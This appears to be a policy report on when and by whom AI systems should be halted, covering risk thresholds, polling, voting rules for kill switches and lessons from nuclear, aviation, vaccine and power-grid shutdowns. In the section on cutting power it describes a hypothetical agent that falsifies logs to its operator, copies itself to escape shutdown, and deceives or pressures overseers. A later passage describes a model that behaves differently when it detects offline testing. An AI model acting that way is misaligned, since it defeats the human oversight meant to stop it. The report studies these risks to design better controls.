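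Under the formula, even people who agree about everything else can want very different thresholds if their exposures differ. These figures all use a 50% starting risk and the same rate of progress.

| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 40 | 9 years | 19% |
| 60 | 13 years | 13% |

Someone with ten years left to live would accept a 48% chance of killing everyone, including someone with sixty years left. Bostrom concluded that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would also favour launching sooner. He rejected the view that nobody gains much from living past 70. That view would favour the young and support a longer wait.

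Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that Bostrom's paper ignores future generations and most of what people care about. Many would refuse a 1% chance of human extinction in return for living to 1,000, and he thought it paternalistic to tell them that they had misunderstood their own interests. Bostrom had left future generations for later work, but Haggstrom considered this a poor defence because policymakers may act on this paper first.

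Bostrom cautioned that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that an old person may want a slower launch for a grandchild's sake. He advised developing the technology quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers could test the real system. He also warned that a pause could backfire, for instance by moving work to less careful countries or by becoming permanent.

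Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people should accept more. This is uncomfortable if a few executives make the decision.

The figures from these models apply to proposals to stop developing advanced AI for years. None of the models gives a threshold for an ordinary halt. Switching off a chatbot for ten days would delay a cure for ageing by ten days at most, and probably not at all.

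### What Americans told pollsters

No major poll in 2026 seems to have had a question about what probability of harm would justify a halt. Several had questions about pauses and off switches, and the answers varied widely with the wording.

In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The statement did not specify who would control the switch or when they could use it. The utility and the hospital in the earlier example could both agree with the statement and still oppose each other on every proposed halt. The institute finished its survey on 11 June, the day before the order against Fable 5, so the respondents had not yet seen what a shutdown was like.

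More polls followed the summer's break-ins. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported one by the Associated Press and NORC. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) offered four choices about the pace of development. Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill.

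| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Politico, September | Whether AI is now so advanced that development should pause | 48% agreed |
| Data for Progress, September | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
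| Quinnipiac, September | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, October | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |

Support for stopping ranges from 21%, when people could choose safety standards instead, to 68%, when they could only accept or reject a single proposal. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. Most people seem to want a graduated response, and a politician who quotes only one of these figures is hiding this.

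The Politico poll also found that six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, according to Frazier. Landymore put the share at about two-thirds. Even on the lower figure, at least 12% of adults saw that much risk and still didn't agree to a pause. For them, a moderate chance of catastrophe was evidently not enough to justify a pause, or a pause seemed unlikely to help.

The polls fit badly with Jones's and Bostrom's predictions about exposure. Jones expected poor people to gamble more readily on AI because extra income would mean more to them. But Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that Americans with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat, while those with higher incomes tended to see it as a benefit. In a Fox News poll, 54% of voters with household incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. Bostrom expected old people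 to be in the greatest hurry for AI, but the AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35.

These questions measured general feelings about AI, not the gambles in the models, so they don't refute either author. A likely explanation is that people doubt they would share in the gains. In Jones's model, everyone gets the same growth, but a truck driver who expects AI to take his job faces the risk without the reward. In the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

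### Is it fair to add up everyone's losses?

For the three parties combined, a halt would cost $505.1 million and the possible loss is $2.11 billion. At a 4% risk, carrying on is better by about $438 million overall. But the utility would bear an average loss of $4 million from a model that it doesn't use and never agreed to.

Economists often defend this kind of sum by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The developer clearly could do so here, but that doesn't help the utility unless the developer actually pays. The sum also depends on who gets counted. With 143 such utilities, the total would favour a halt, so an analyst who overlooks bystanders will set the threshold too high.

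Paying the utility could settle most of its complaint, but money can't compensate someone who dies. Haggstrom argued that risks on that scale require informed consent. He accepted that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, since anyone could refuse. He proposed that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

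Nobody applies such a rule to ordinary risks. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and aircraft endanger people on the ground who can't afford to fly. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that exposing people to a risk is fair if the risk is part of a system of shared risks that works to their advantage. The risk to pedestrians meets this condition, because most of them also ride in cars or buy goods that arrive by road. The risk to the utility's customers might meet it too, but someone would have to show that AI brought them a benefit such as cheaper medicine.

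A halt can also endanger people without their consent. The hospital's patients didn't agree to lose a model that helps their doctors. Their claim is arguably weaker than a bystander's, because they would lose a benefit the model gave them, while a bystander would lose something the developer never had a right to risk. That difference would matter little to a patient who needed the model that week.

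One reasonable compromise is to add up everyone's losses but also limit the risk to any one person who gains nothing. Britain's nuclear limit for members of the public, a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, works this way. Suppose the 4% risk of an attack is for one year, and an attack would kill 1 in 1,000 of the utility's customers by cutting off their power. Each customer's risk of death would be 1 in 25,000, which is below the limit, so the decision could depend on total expected losses. If the attack would kill 1 in 100, each customer's risk would be 1 in 2,500, and the developer would have to shut down the model however much it would lose.

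## Who should decide, and how many should have to agree?

When a developer, a hospital and an electricity utility want different thresholds for shutdown, the outcome depends on which of them controls the kill switch. If several people share control, the outcome also depends on how many of them must agree.

The number of officials who must agree to halt an AI system changes the group's threshold for a halt, even when each official's own threshold stays the same. Suppose five officials would each halt a system at a 3.1% chance of an attack, but they read the evidence differently and put the chance at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 10%. If any one of them can order a halt, the most worried official will do so. If three must agree, the system keeps running, because only two estimates are above 3.1%. If all five must agree, the least worried official can block a halt.

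Voting also ignores how high or low each official's estimate is. The average of the five estimates is 3.5%, so if the officials are equally credible, a halt is justified and a majority vote leads to the wrong decision. The officials would do better to compare estimates before deciding, if they have time.

### Five people and one switch

Suppose five people independently judge whether to shut down an AI system. Each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is no threat and a 70% chance of detecting a threat when there is one. If any one of them can shut the system down, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the chance of detecting a real threat is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%.

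The last column of the table applies each rule to the compromised model from earlier. The chance of an attack is 4%, and a halt would cost $500 million and would avert 80% of a $20 billion loss.

| Votes needed | False alarms | Real threats detected | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.8% | $290 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 96.9% | $210 million |
| 3 | 0.1% | 83.7% | $282 million |
| 4 | 0.003% | 52.8% | $473 million |
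| 5 | 0.00003% | 16.8% | $696 million |

One person deciding alone would cost $390 million on average, so a group of five can do much better or much worse than an individual.

Requiring two of the five votes to halt works best here. Each vote to halt multiplies the odds of a real threat by 14 (0.70 / 0.05), and each vote against multiplies them by about 0.32 (0.30 / 0.95). If only one person votes to halt, the chance of an attack drops from 4% to 0.6%, well below the break-even probability of 3.1%. With two votes to halt it is about 20%, and with three it is 92%. Requiring three votes would therefore leave the system running at a 20% chance of an attack when only two people vote to halt.

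The best number of people to require depends on the cost of the halt. If a narrower measure cost $50 million and averted the same harm, it would break even at a 0.3% probability of harm, and any one person should be able to order it. A $4 billion halt would break even at 25%, so three people should have to agree.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Five people who all trust the same faulty monitor decide no better than one person. If they always vote alike, every rule in the table gives a 5% false alarm rate and a 70% detection rate.

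Partial dependence also removes much of the benefit of having five people vote. Suppose the five vote identically half the time, because they have all read the same report, and judge independently otherwise. If three must agree, false alarms rise from 0.1% to 2.6%, and detection falls from 84% to 77%. If any one of them can halt the system, detection falls from 99.8% to 85%, and adding more people can't raise it further.

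Adding a decision-maker helps more if that person sees different evidence from the others. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* similarly argues that limits on a data centre's energy would be imperfect, but that their failures may be only partly correlated with those of company rules, cloud oversight or chip controls. A developer, a cloud provider and a data centre operator might likewise make different mistakes, provided they don't all rely on the developer's logs.

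### The unilateralist's curse

The high false-alarm rate when any one person can act is one case of a more general problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members can each take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all care only about the common good, the group will take the step more often than it should, because the person who most overestimates its value will go ahead. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much.

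Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. Someone who shares control of a kill switch could follow it by asking why the others haven't acted. They may not have seen the evidence, in which case the right response is to show it to them. If they have seen it and disagree, that is a reason to doubt one's own estimate.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues conceded history doesn't clearly support their principle. The objection is somewhat persuasive for kill switches. An engineer who stops a dangerous test while colleagues hesitate is acting alone, and a rule that discouraged this would have made OpenAI's mistake of 27 June more likely.

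The curse is also less harmful when other people can undo the step, as they can with most halts but not with the publication of a model's weights. This favours letting one person order a short halt and requiring more people to extend it. Suppose any of the five can stop the system for a day, at a cost of $50 million, and two must agree to extend the halt to the full ten days. When there is no threat, halts then cost about $21 million on average, compared with $113 million if one person could order all ten days. A real threat still has a 99.8% chance of prompting at least a one-day halt.

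### Chains, committees and independent switches

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz analysed how organisations approve projects when their members make mistakes. In a committee, everyone judges at once, and a set number must approve. In a hierarchy, a project has to pass each level in turn, so anyone can block it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and anyone who rejects a project passes it to someone else.

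These results also apply to kill switches if we treat each proposed halt as a project. Sah and Stiglitz found that the worse the projects are on average, the more people should have to approve them. A group that keeps receiving proposals for needless or very expensive halts should therefore require more votes. Majority rule is best when members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and when approving every project would break even. Neither condition holds for the compromised model. Each person is much more likely to miss a threat than to raise a false alarm, and always halting leads to smaller losses than never halting. Both facts favour requiring fewer votes than a majority, which agrees with the table.

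They also considered effort and delay. A committee takes the most staff time, because everybody examines every case, but it decides the fastest, and a hierarchy decides the slowest. If three managers each need two hours to assess an alert, a committee can answer in two hours, while a hierarchy may take six. Companies that send alerts up a hierarchy to save senior managers' time could lose several hours while an agent is spreading.

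A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually inefficient. In the voting example, too, the rule with the lowest loss lies between the two extremes.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let one person decide. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the homeland security secretary would order a halt in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Consulting them can improve the evidence without giving either of them a veto. If all three officials had to agree, and each judged as accurately as the people in the voting example, they would order a halt for only 34% of real threats.

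### Developer, regulator, court or automatic trigger

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier note that it is unclear who would use the switches lawmakers want, or what the switches would shut off. The main candidates for operating them have different strengths.

| Who decides | Speed | Information | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes to hours | Has the model's logs and test results, but may know little about the victims | Pays for the halt, while others may suffer most of the harm |
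| Regulator | Hours to weeks | Depends on what companies disclose, but can compare several of them | Fears blame and may be in a dispute with the company |
| Court | Hours at best, often months | Hears both sides, but may lack technical knowledge | Usually has no stake in the result |
| Automatic trigger | Seconds | Only what its designers chose to measure | None of its own, but its designers may have one |

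A developer is the obvious choice to order a fast, narrow halt, since it already has the controls and the logs. But it shouldn't be the only one able to do so, because halting a system could put it at a competitive disadvantage, as Michael Vermeer warned.

A regulator can take account of losses that the developer ignores, but it may ignore others. A US official, for example, might give little weight to a hospital in Lyon that loses its software. A commentary in CyberScoop argues that the AI Kill Switch Act would leave too much to the discretion of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would reinforce European fears that Washington could shut down American technology at will. The June order did not ease those fears. Rozenshtein argues, according to a summary in the Small Wars Journal, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework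 for when to use it.

Automatic triggers are common in industry. Feldgoise and colleagues mention refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems stop a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Nitzberg told Hall about a version for AI in which every data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities each minute and would stop working without one. If the chips needed messages from all of five authorities, any one authority could halt them by staying silent, but if one message was enough, all five would have to stay silent.

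This design is quick and doesn't depend on the AI system's cooperation, but any communications failure could cause a false alarm. If the signal failed by accident once in a million minutes, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year would be about 41%. Engineers could reduce this risk by requiring several missed messages in a row, but that would make the switch slower. Attackers would also have a strong reason to block or forge the signal.

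An automatic trigger still depends on human judgement, because someone has to choose its settings in advance. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that all kill switches depend on companies deciding beforehand how they will respond. Deciding well is easier when there is no incident under way, but the people deciding can't foresee everything.

### Why officials could not simply cut the power

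Deciding who may order a shutdown doesn't help much if nobody can carry out the order quickly. Colgan and colleagues concluded that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. Grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer because of what its computers are doing to people far away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026).

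Colgan and colleagues describe a case less serious than a threat to civilisation, which might lead officials to ignore the law. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer can't shut the agent down, because the licence gave it no control over the adapted version or the machines running it.

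Officials would first have to find the agent. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the agent could be at any of many small, inconspicuous sites. If the data centre's operator refused to act, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time. Cutting the grid connection might not work, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost grid power. An agent that could copy itself elsewhere before officials acted would probably survive.

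A dispute about the evidence can also cause the delay. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why officials might be able to stop an AI system only by cutting its power: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the system has compromised its controls, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. If a halt needs many votes, the system only has to mislead enough voters to block it.

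They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This seems right, because a vague power to order a shutdown leaves a utility without instructions on which cable to disconnect or protection from being sued for disconnecting it.

### A slow switch has to be used sooner

In an earlier example, one alarm raised the chance that a model was compromised to 15%, and a second, independent alarm raised it to 77%. Suppose the first alarm comes ten days before an attack and the second comes two days before. A developer that can stop the model within an hour can wait for the second alarm, and will halt about three compromised models for each sound one. An official who needs a week to get a court order has to act on the first alarm, and will halt more than five sound models for each compromised one.

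The slow switch doesn't lower the break-even probability, and may raise it. If the attacker does most of the damage during the week of delay, so that the halt averts only 20% of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 12.5%. The first alarm is barely enough to justify that halt. If the alarm had raised the chance to just 10%, only a fast switch would have been worth using.

Officials can avoid part of this problem by asking a judge for a halt order after the first alarm and using it only if the second one comes. Preparing the order costs little compared with $50 million a day in lost service, so a law could reasonably allow it on much weaker evidence than the halt itself. The judge would need to limit how long the unused order remained valid.

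### Reasons, expiry dates and appeals

One person's quick decision to halt an AI system is easier to accept if other people can correct it soon afterwards. To do that, they need to know the reasons for the halt, and the developer needs the reasons to know what to repair. If some of the reasons are too dangerous to publish, a judge and the developer's staff with security clearance can see them while the public gets a summary.

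Putting an expiry date on a shutdown order makes officials review the evidence again. This matters especially if an official who orders a needless halt would rather leave it in place than admit the mistake. The first order could last a few days and later ones longer, and each extension could require more people's approval.

An appeal works like another vote. Suppose one official can order a halt, but it lasts only if an appeal body agrees, and each is as accurate as a person in the voting example. Only 0.25% of harmless systems would stay halted, but only 49% of dangerous ones would too. An appeal body that overturned only clear mistakes would keep more dangerous systems offline, but also more harmless ones. Under either standard, the halt should usually remain in force during the appeal, as it would under H.R. 9917, because otherwise a developer could keep a dangerous system running just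 by appealing. Since a harmless system could also be offline during that time, the appeal has to be quick.

### Who has to prove what before a restart?

Officials normally have to show that a system is dangerous before they halt it, but afterwards the developer may have to show that it is safe. Part of this shift follows from the evidence that caused the halt, rather than from a change in the rules. In the earlier sequential test, three alerts in a row were enough to stop a model. It would take 25 quiet tests to cancel out those alerts, and 51 to clear the model.

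Costs can also shift the burden of proof. Suppose $200 million of the $500 million cost of a ten-day halt goes on moving users to backup systems. Once they have moved, another ten days costs only $300 million, so the break-even probability drops from 3.1% to 1.9%. Evidence too weak to justify starting a halt can then be strong enough to justify continuing one. If the backups wear out or users' losses grow each week, continuing a halt can instead require stronger evidence than starting one.

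Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a very demanding restart test in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want countries to build the ability to halt advanced AI everywhere, and they expect countries will need to use it. Because they think AI is likely to cause human extinction if development continues as it is, they would keep the halt in place until the field had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without catastrophic risk. They think this might take decades of research. Applied to one chatbot with a repairable flaw, the same test would keep a useful product offline long after the danger had passed.

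Halting a system also makes its safety harder to prove, because some faults appear only in use. Suppose a dangerous model sets off alerts in 20% of live tests but only 10% of offline ones, because it can often detect that it is offline, while a harmless model sets them off in 5% of both. Cancelling out the three alerts would take 77 offline tests without an alert, compared with 25 live ones. If restarting requires evidence that only a running system can produce, the halt may become permanent even though nobody decided that it should.

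If no new evidence arrives, a system shut down under an order with an expiry date can restart when the order expires, while a system subject to a restart test stays off. A law can combine the two by requiring officials to justify the first extension and, if they succeed, requiring the developer to pass a published test before restarting the system. The test should specify the fault, the repair and the results needed to pass.

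The developer could gather some of the missing evidence by restarting the system in stages, with close monitoring and a few trusted users, much as Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5. This would reveal more about faults in the model than about how criminals would use it, because trusted users are unlikely to attack anyone.

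## What have other industries learned about stopping early?

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, vaccines and power lines have had to decide whether to stop something on incomplete evidence of danger. They had more data than anyone yet has about AI, and official inquiries later examined several of their decisions in detail. Stock exchanges and clinical trials rely less on judgement at the time because their rules specify in advance what should trigger a stop.

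### Davis-Besse and the demand for proof

Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators of four US reactors found cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way round a nozzle, the pressure inside could shoot the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the nozzles meant shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002.

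Nobody had seen a crack at Davis-Besse, but inspections had found cracks in all six other reactors from the same manufacturer, according to *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2002). Laplace's rule of succession, a cautious way to extend a short run of results, adds one cracked reactor and one uncracked reactor to the record, which gives a 7 in 8 chance that Davis-Besse had cracks too. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, to which the agency's lawyers had no legal objection, and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November.

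FirstEnergy objected that an extra shutdown would be expensive, might affect northwestern Ohio's electricity supply in winter and would expose inspectors to more radiation. It offered to stop on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler and have a dedicated operator ready to respond to an accident. On 28 November about a dozen staff met to consider the offer, and three of them voted to go ahead with the order. The manager who had called the meeting then asked them to vote on a different question, whether they thought a nozzle would fail or anything comparably serious would happen before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order.

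The second vote set a far higher threshold than the first, though the two sound similar. An accident with a 10% chance is unlikely, yet no regulator would knowingly let a reactor run at that risk. Someone who wanted to stop the plant at a 1% risk could not express that in the second vote.

Many NRC staff also told the inspector general that they would not act against a plant without absolute proof of a violation, although the regulations required only a lack of "reasonable assurance" of safety. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called this a catch-22, because the NRC could get that proof only by shutting down the plant. One senior official also cited the burden of litigation. But FirstEnergy's president told the inspector general that the company would have shut the plant down voluntarily if the NRC had called and said it was necessary.

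The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak, and a chance of about 1 in 370 that such a leak would damage the core. The combined risk of core damage was about 1 in 18,500 a year. NRC guidance at the time was generally to refuse any change that added 1 in 100,000 or more to that annual risk. For the seven extra weeks, GAO reported a risk of 1 in 200,000, ten times the limit in another NRC guideline for temporary exceptions. NRC officials disputed that they had used this number, and said they had accepted much higher temporary risks at other plants.

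In February inspectors found five cracked nozzles, none of them close to failing. In March workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid in the leaking water had eaten through six inches of steel, and only a thin stainless-steel lining still held the coolant in. The plant stayed closed for two years.

The NRC's estimate had left out the corrosion, which made a large difference to the break-even point. Suppose that seven weeks offline would have cost $50 million. At a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage, stopping early was worthwhile only if an accident would have cost more than $10 trillion. The NRC's later precursor analysis put the annual chance of core damage at the damaged plant at 6 in 1,000, or about 1 in 1,200 over seven weeks. At that probability, the break-even accident cost falls to about $62 billion.

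The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected most of the inspector general's findings. In Meserve (2003), *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, he pointed out that staff had forecast the cracks correctly, and he called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to fault them for corrosion they didn't know about. This is a fair defence of the crack forecast but a weaker one of the decision, because consultants to GAO thought the staff should have anticipated corrosion. French plants had already experienced it, and an internal NRC memo had raised the possibility in 1994. The consultants also believed that a proper margin of error would have been so wide that the estimate was of questionable value.

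GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant and had instead used its rules for licence changes. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC disagreed.

### The 737 MAX and the risk before the repair

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down. According to FlightGlobal, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive on 7 November to remind pilots how to respond. Boeing started work on a permanent fix.

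In December FAA staff projected that without the fix, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes in 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The projection appears in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic staff wrote in 2020. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reported that the risk was above the agency's own guideline. The FAA expected the fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft in the five months between the two crashes.

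The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes assumed that the fault would stay in place for 30 years, but the fix was due by July, so the decision to ground the fleet depended on the risk before then. If the crashes were spread evenly, the estimate implies about one for every 9,600 years that a single aircraft is in service. With 400 aircraft in service for seven months, the chance of a crash before the fix was about 2.4%. If grounding them would have cost $800 million and another crash would have cost $2 billion, counting lives, the break-even probability is 40%. On these figures, the FAA was right to wait.

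The estimate was unreliable because FAA staff had assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS misfired, although one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator. If half of pilots would fail, the chance of a crash before July rises from 2.4% to about 70%, and grounding is clearly worthwhile. Staff also had reason to doubt the low figure at the time, because the MAX had crashed after fewer than 200 aircraft-years in service, about fifty times sooner than they were now predicting. The directive would have had to make pilots far more reliable to explain the difference.

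The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision by saying the agency had thought the directive was sufficient, according to Aerospace America. He also told Congress that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash. But in later written answers, which the House Transportation Committee quoted, he acknowledged that the agency had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS. Ali Bahrami, who was in charge of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he wasn't familiar with the details of the analysis. The committee never established which senior officials had seen it.

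Even after the second crash, the FAA waited three days to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, while China, the European Union and others banned it. According to AVweb, the first flight data were too coarse to compare with data from the Lion Air crash, and some information suggested that the MCAS flight-control software might not have been responsible. Two crashes of a new model within five months were already strong evidence of a common cause, but the FAA was again looking for proof.

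The grounding lasted 20 months. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) reports that reviews during that time identified seven safety issues that contributed to the two accidents. The repair officials were waiting for in December 2018 might therefore not have been enough, and they learned this only because they had grounded the fleet and examined it thoroughly.

The transport department's inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as whether to ground a fleet, and the FAA agreed, according to HSToday. In 2022, a National Academies panel made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's risk method. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

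The NRC and the FAA made similar mistakes. Both accepted a risk above their own guidelines and relied on someone to react correctly in a crisis. At Davis-Besse that person was the dedicated operator, and the NRC dropped the order before learning that FirstEnergy had intended to give the job to someone with other duties.

### Six clots in 6.8 million doses

US health agencies had a much lower threshold in April 2021. After about 6.8 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare type of blood clot combined with a low platelet count, and one had died. On 13 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA recommended pausing use of the vaccine.

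The agencies published no numerical threshold. Six cases were fewer than one per million doses, but the combination was so unusual that chance was a poor explanation, and European regulators had just linked the same condition to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. Doctors also needed a warning, because heparin, a common treatment for clots, can make this kind worse. The pause disrupted vaccination relatively little, since the vaccine had accounted for less than 5% of US doses and two others were available.

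Ten days later, the CDC and its advisers had found 15 cases, three of them fatal. They then compared the harms and benefits of giving a million doses.

| Recipients | Clotting cases expected | COVID-19 hospital admissions prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18 to 49 | 7 | 297 | 6 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 1 | 2,454 | 394 |

The advisory committee voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccination for all adults. Some who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women. The agencies lifted the pause the same day and added a warning about the clots.

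Whether a longer pause would have saved lives depends on how many people would have switched to another vaccine. If a fifth of clotting cases were fatal, as among the first 15, a million doses given to women under 50 would kill one or two of them. Stopping those doses would prevent more deaths than it caused only if more than about three-quarters of the women promptly got another vaccine. Among women over 50, nearly all would have had to switch. A pause for younger women alone would therefore probably have been better, though on 13 April officials had only six cases to judge the pattern from.

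The pause damaged the vaccine's reputation. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans who thought it safe fell from 52% to 37% within days, while confidence in the other two vaccines barely changed. Yet in an Axios-Ipsos poll, almost nine in ten of those who had heard of the pause thought it was the responsible decision. Total daily vaccinations began to fall at about the same time, but it is difficult to blame the pause, because most people who were eager to be vaccinated had already had a dose.

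The danger also turned out to be greater than it first looked. By the spring of 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, a little over three per million doses, and nine of them were fatal. The reported rate had more than tripled since the pause, partly because doctors now knew what to look for. In May the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another. The first reports of a new harm often undercount it, which is a good reason to investigate before the numbers look alarming.

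### Cutting the power before a fire

In dry, windy weather, California's utilities regularly have to decide whether to switch off the electricity before a damaged line starts a wildfire. In November 2018 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) warned customers of a possible shutoff in several northern counties, but left the power on. On the morning of 8 November one of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. That afternoon the company announced that it would not shut off the power, because the weather hadn't met its criteria. The planned shutoff probably wouldn't have included the line that started the fire anyway.

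The following October, PG&E went much further and cut power to more than 900,000 homes and businesses in a single shutoff. During a smaller shutoff a few days earlier, it had left some transmission lines on, and one of them started the Kincade Fire. An early halt that covers the wrong equipment still disrupts people just as much, but it prevents little of the harm.

To decide whether to shut off power, a utility forecasts wind, humidity and the dryness of vegetation for each part of its network. It then estimates how likely its lines are to start a fire there and how far the fire would spread, and compares that risk with the harm of an outage. Southern California Edison has estimated the financial cost of each shutoff at roughly $250 per customer, and adds an estimate of deaths and injuries based on earlier blackouts.

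Suppose a windstorm threatens a district of 20,000 customers, where a fire would cause $2 billion of damage. Nine-tenths of the risk comes from a few lines on a ridge, which serve 2,000 of them. Using only the $250 figure, the break-even probabilities are:

| Area switched off | Cost of the outage | Fire damage averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ridge | $500,000 | $1.8 billion | 0.03% |
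| The whole district | $5 million | $2 billion | 0.25% |

At a 1% chance of fire, switching off the ridge is easily worthwhile. Extending the shutoff to the rest of the district would cost another $4.5 million and prevent another $200 million of damage if there were a fire, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of fire is above 2.25%. This is why California's utilities have spent heavily on switches that let them isolate smaller areas.

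The break-even probability also depends on how much harm an outage does. Shops lose food and sales, and people who depend on electric medical equipment can die. Before the first big shutoff of October 2019, Michael Wara of Stanford University estimated that it could cost as much as $2.5 billion for about 800,000 customers, or roughly $3,100 each. At that cost, the break-even probability for the whole district rises to about 3.1%.

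California's Public Utilities Commission concluded in June 2021 that the three largest utilities had not properly identified or weighed these harms before the 2019 shutoffs. It ordered them to forgo the revenue from electricity they didn't deliver during future shutoffs, until they showed improvement. The criticism was deserved, because a utility has to weigh the risk of fire against the harms of a shutoff to know whether the shutoff is worth it.

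The utilities had a financial reason to overlook customers' losses from power shutoffs. PG&E had filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing about $30 billion in potential wildfire claims, while its customers bore most of the losses from a shutoff. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that customers could not sue PG&E for negligence over the 2019 outages. An AI developer's financial exposure is almost the reverse, so a regulator would need to push it to halt earlier, whereas California had to push the utilities to be less quick to cut power.

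### When a number makes the decision

US stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to argue about the evidence first. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes on every US stock exchange. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The first two limits don't apply in the last 35 minutes of normal trading. The exchanges don't need to know why prices are falling, and no official has to take the blame for stopping trading. The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020.

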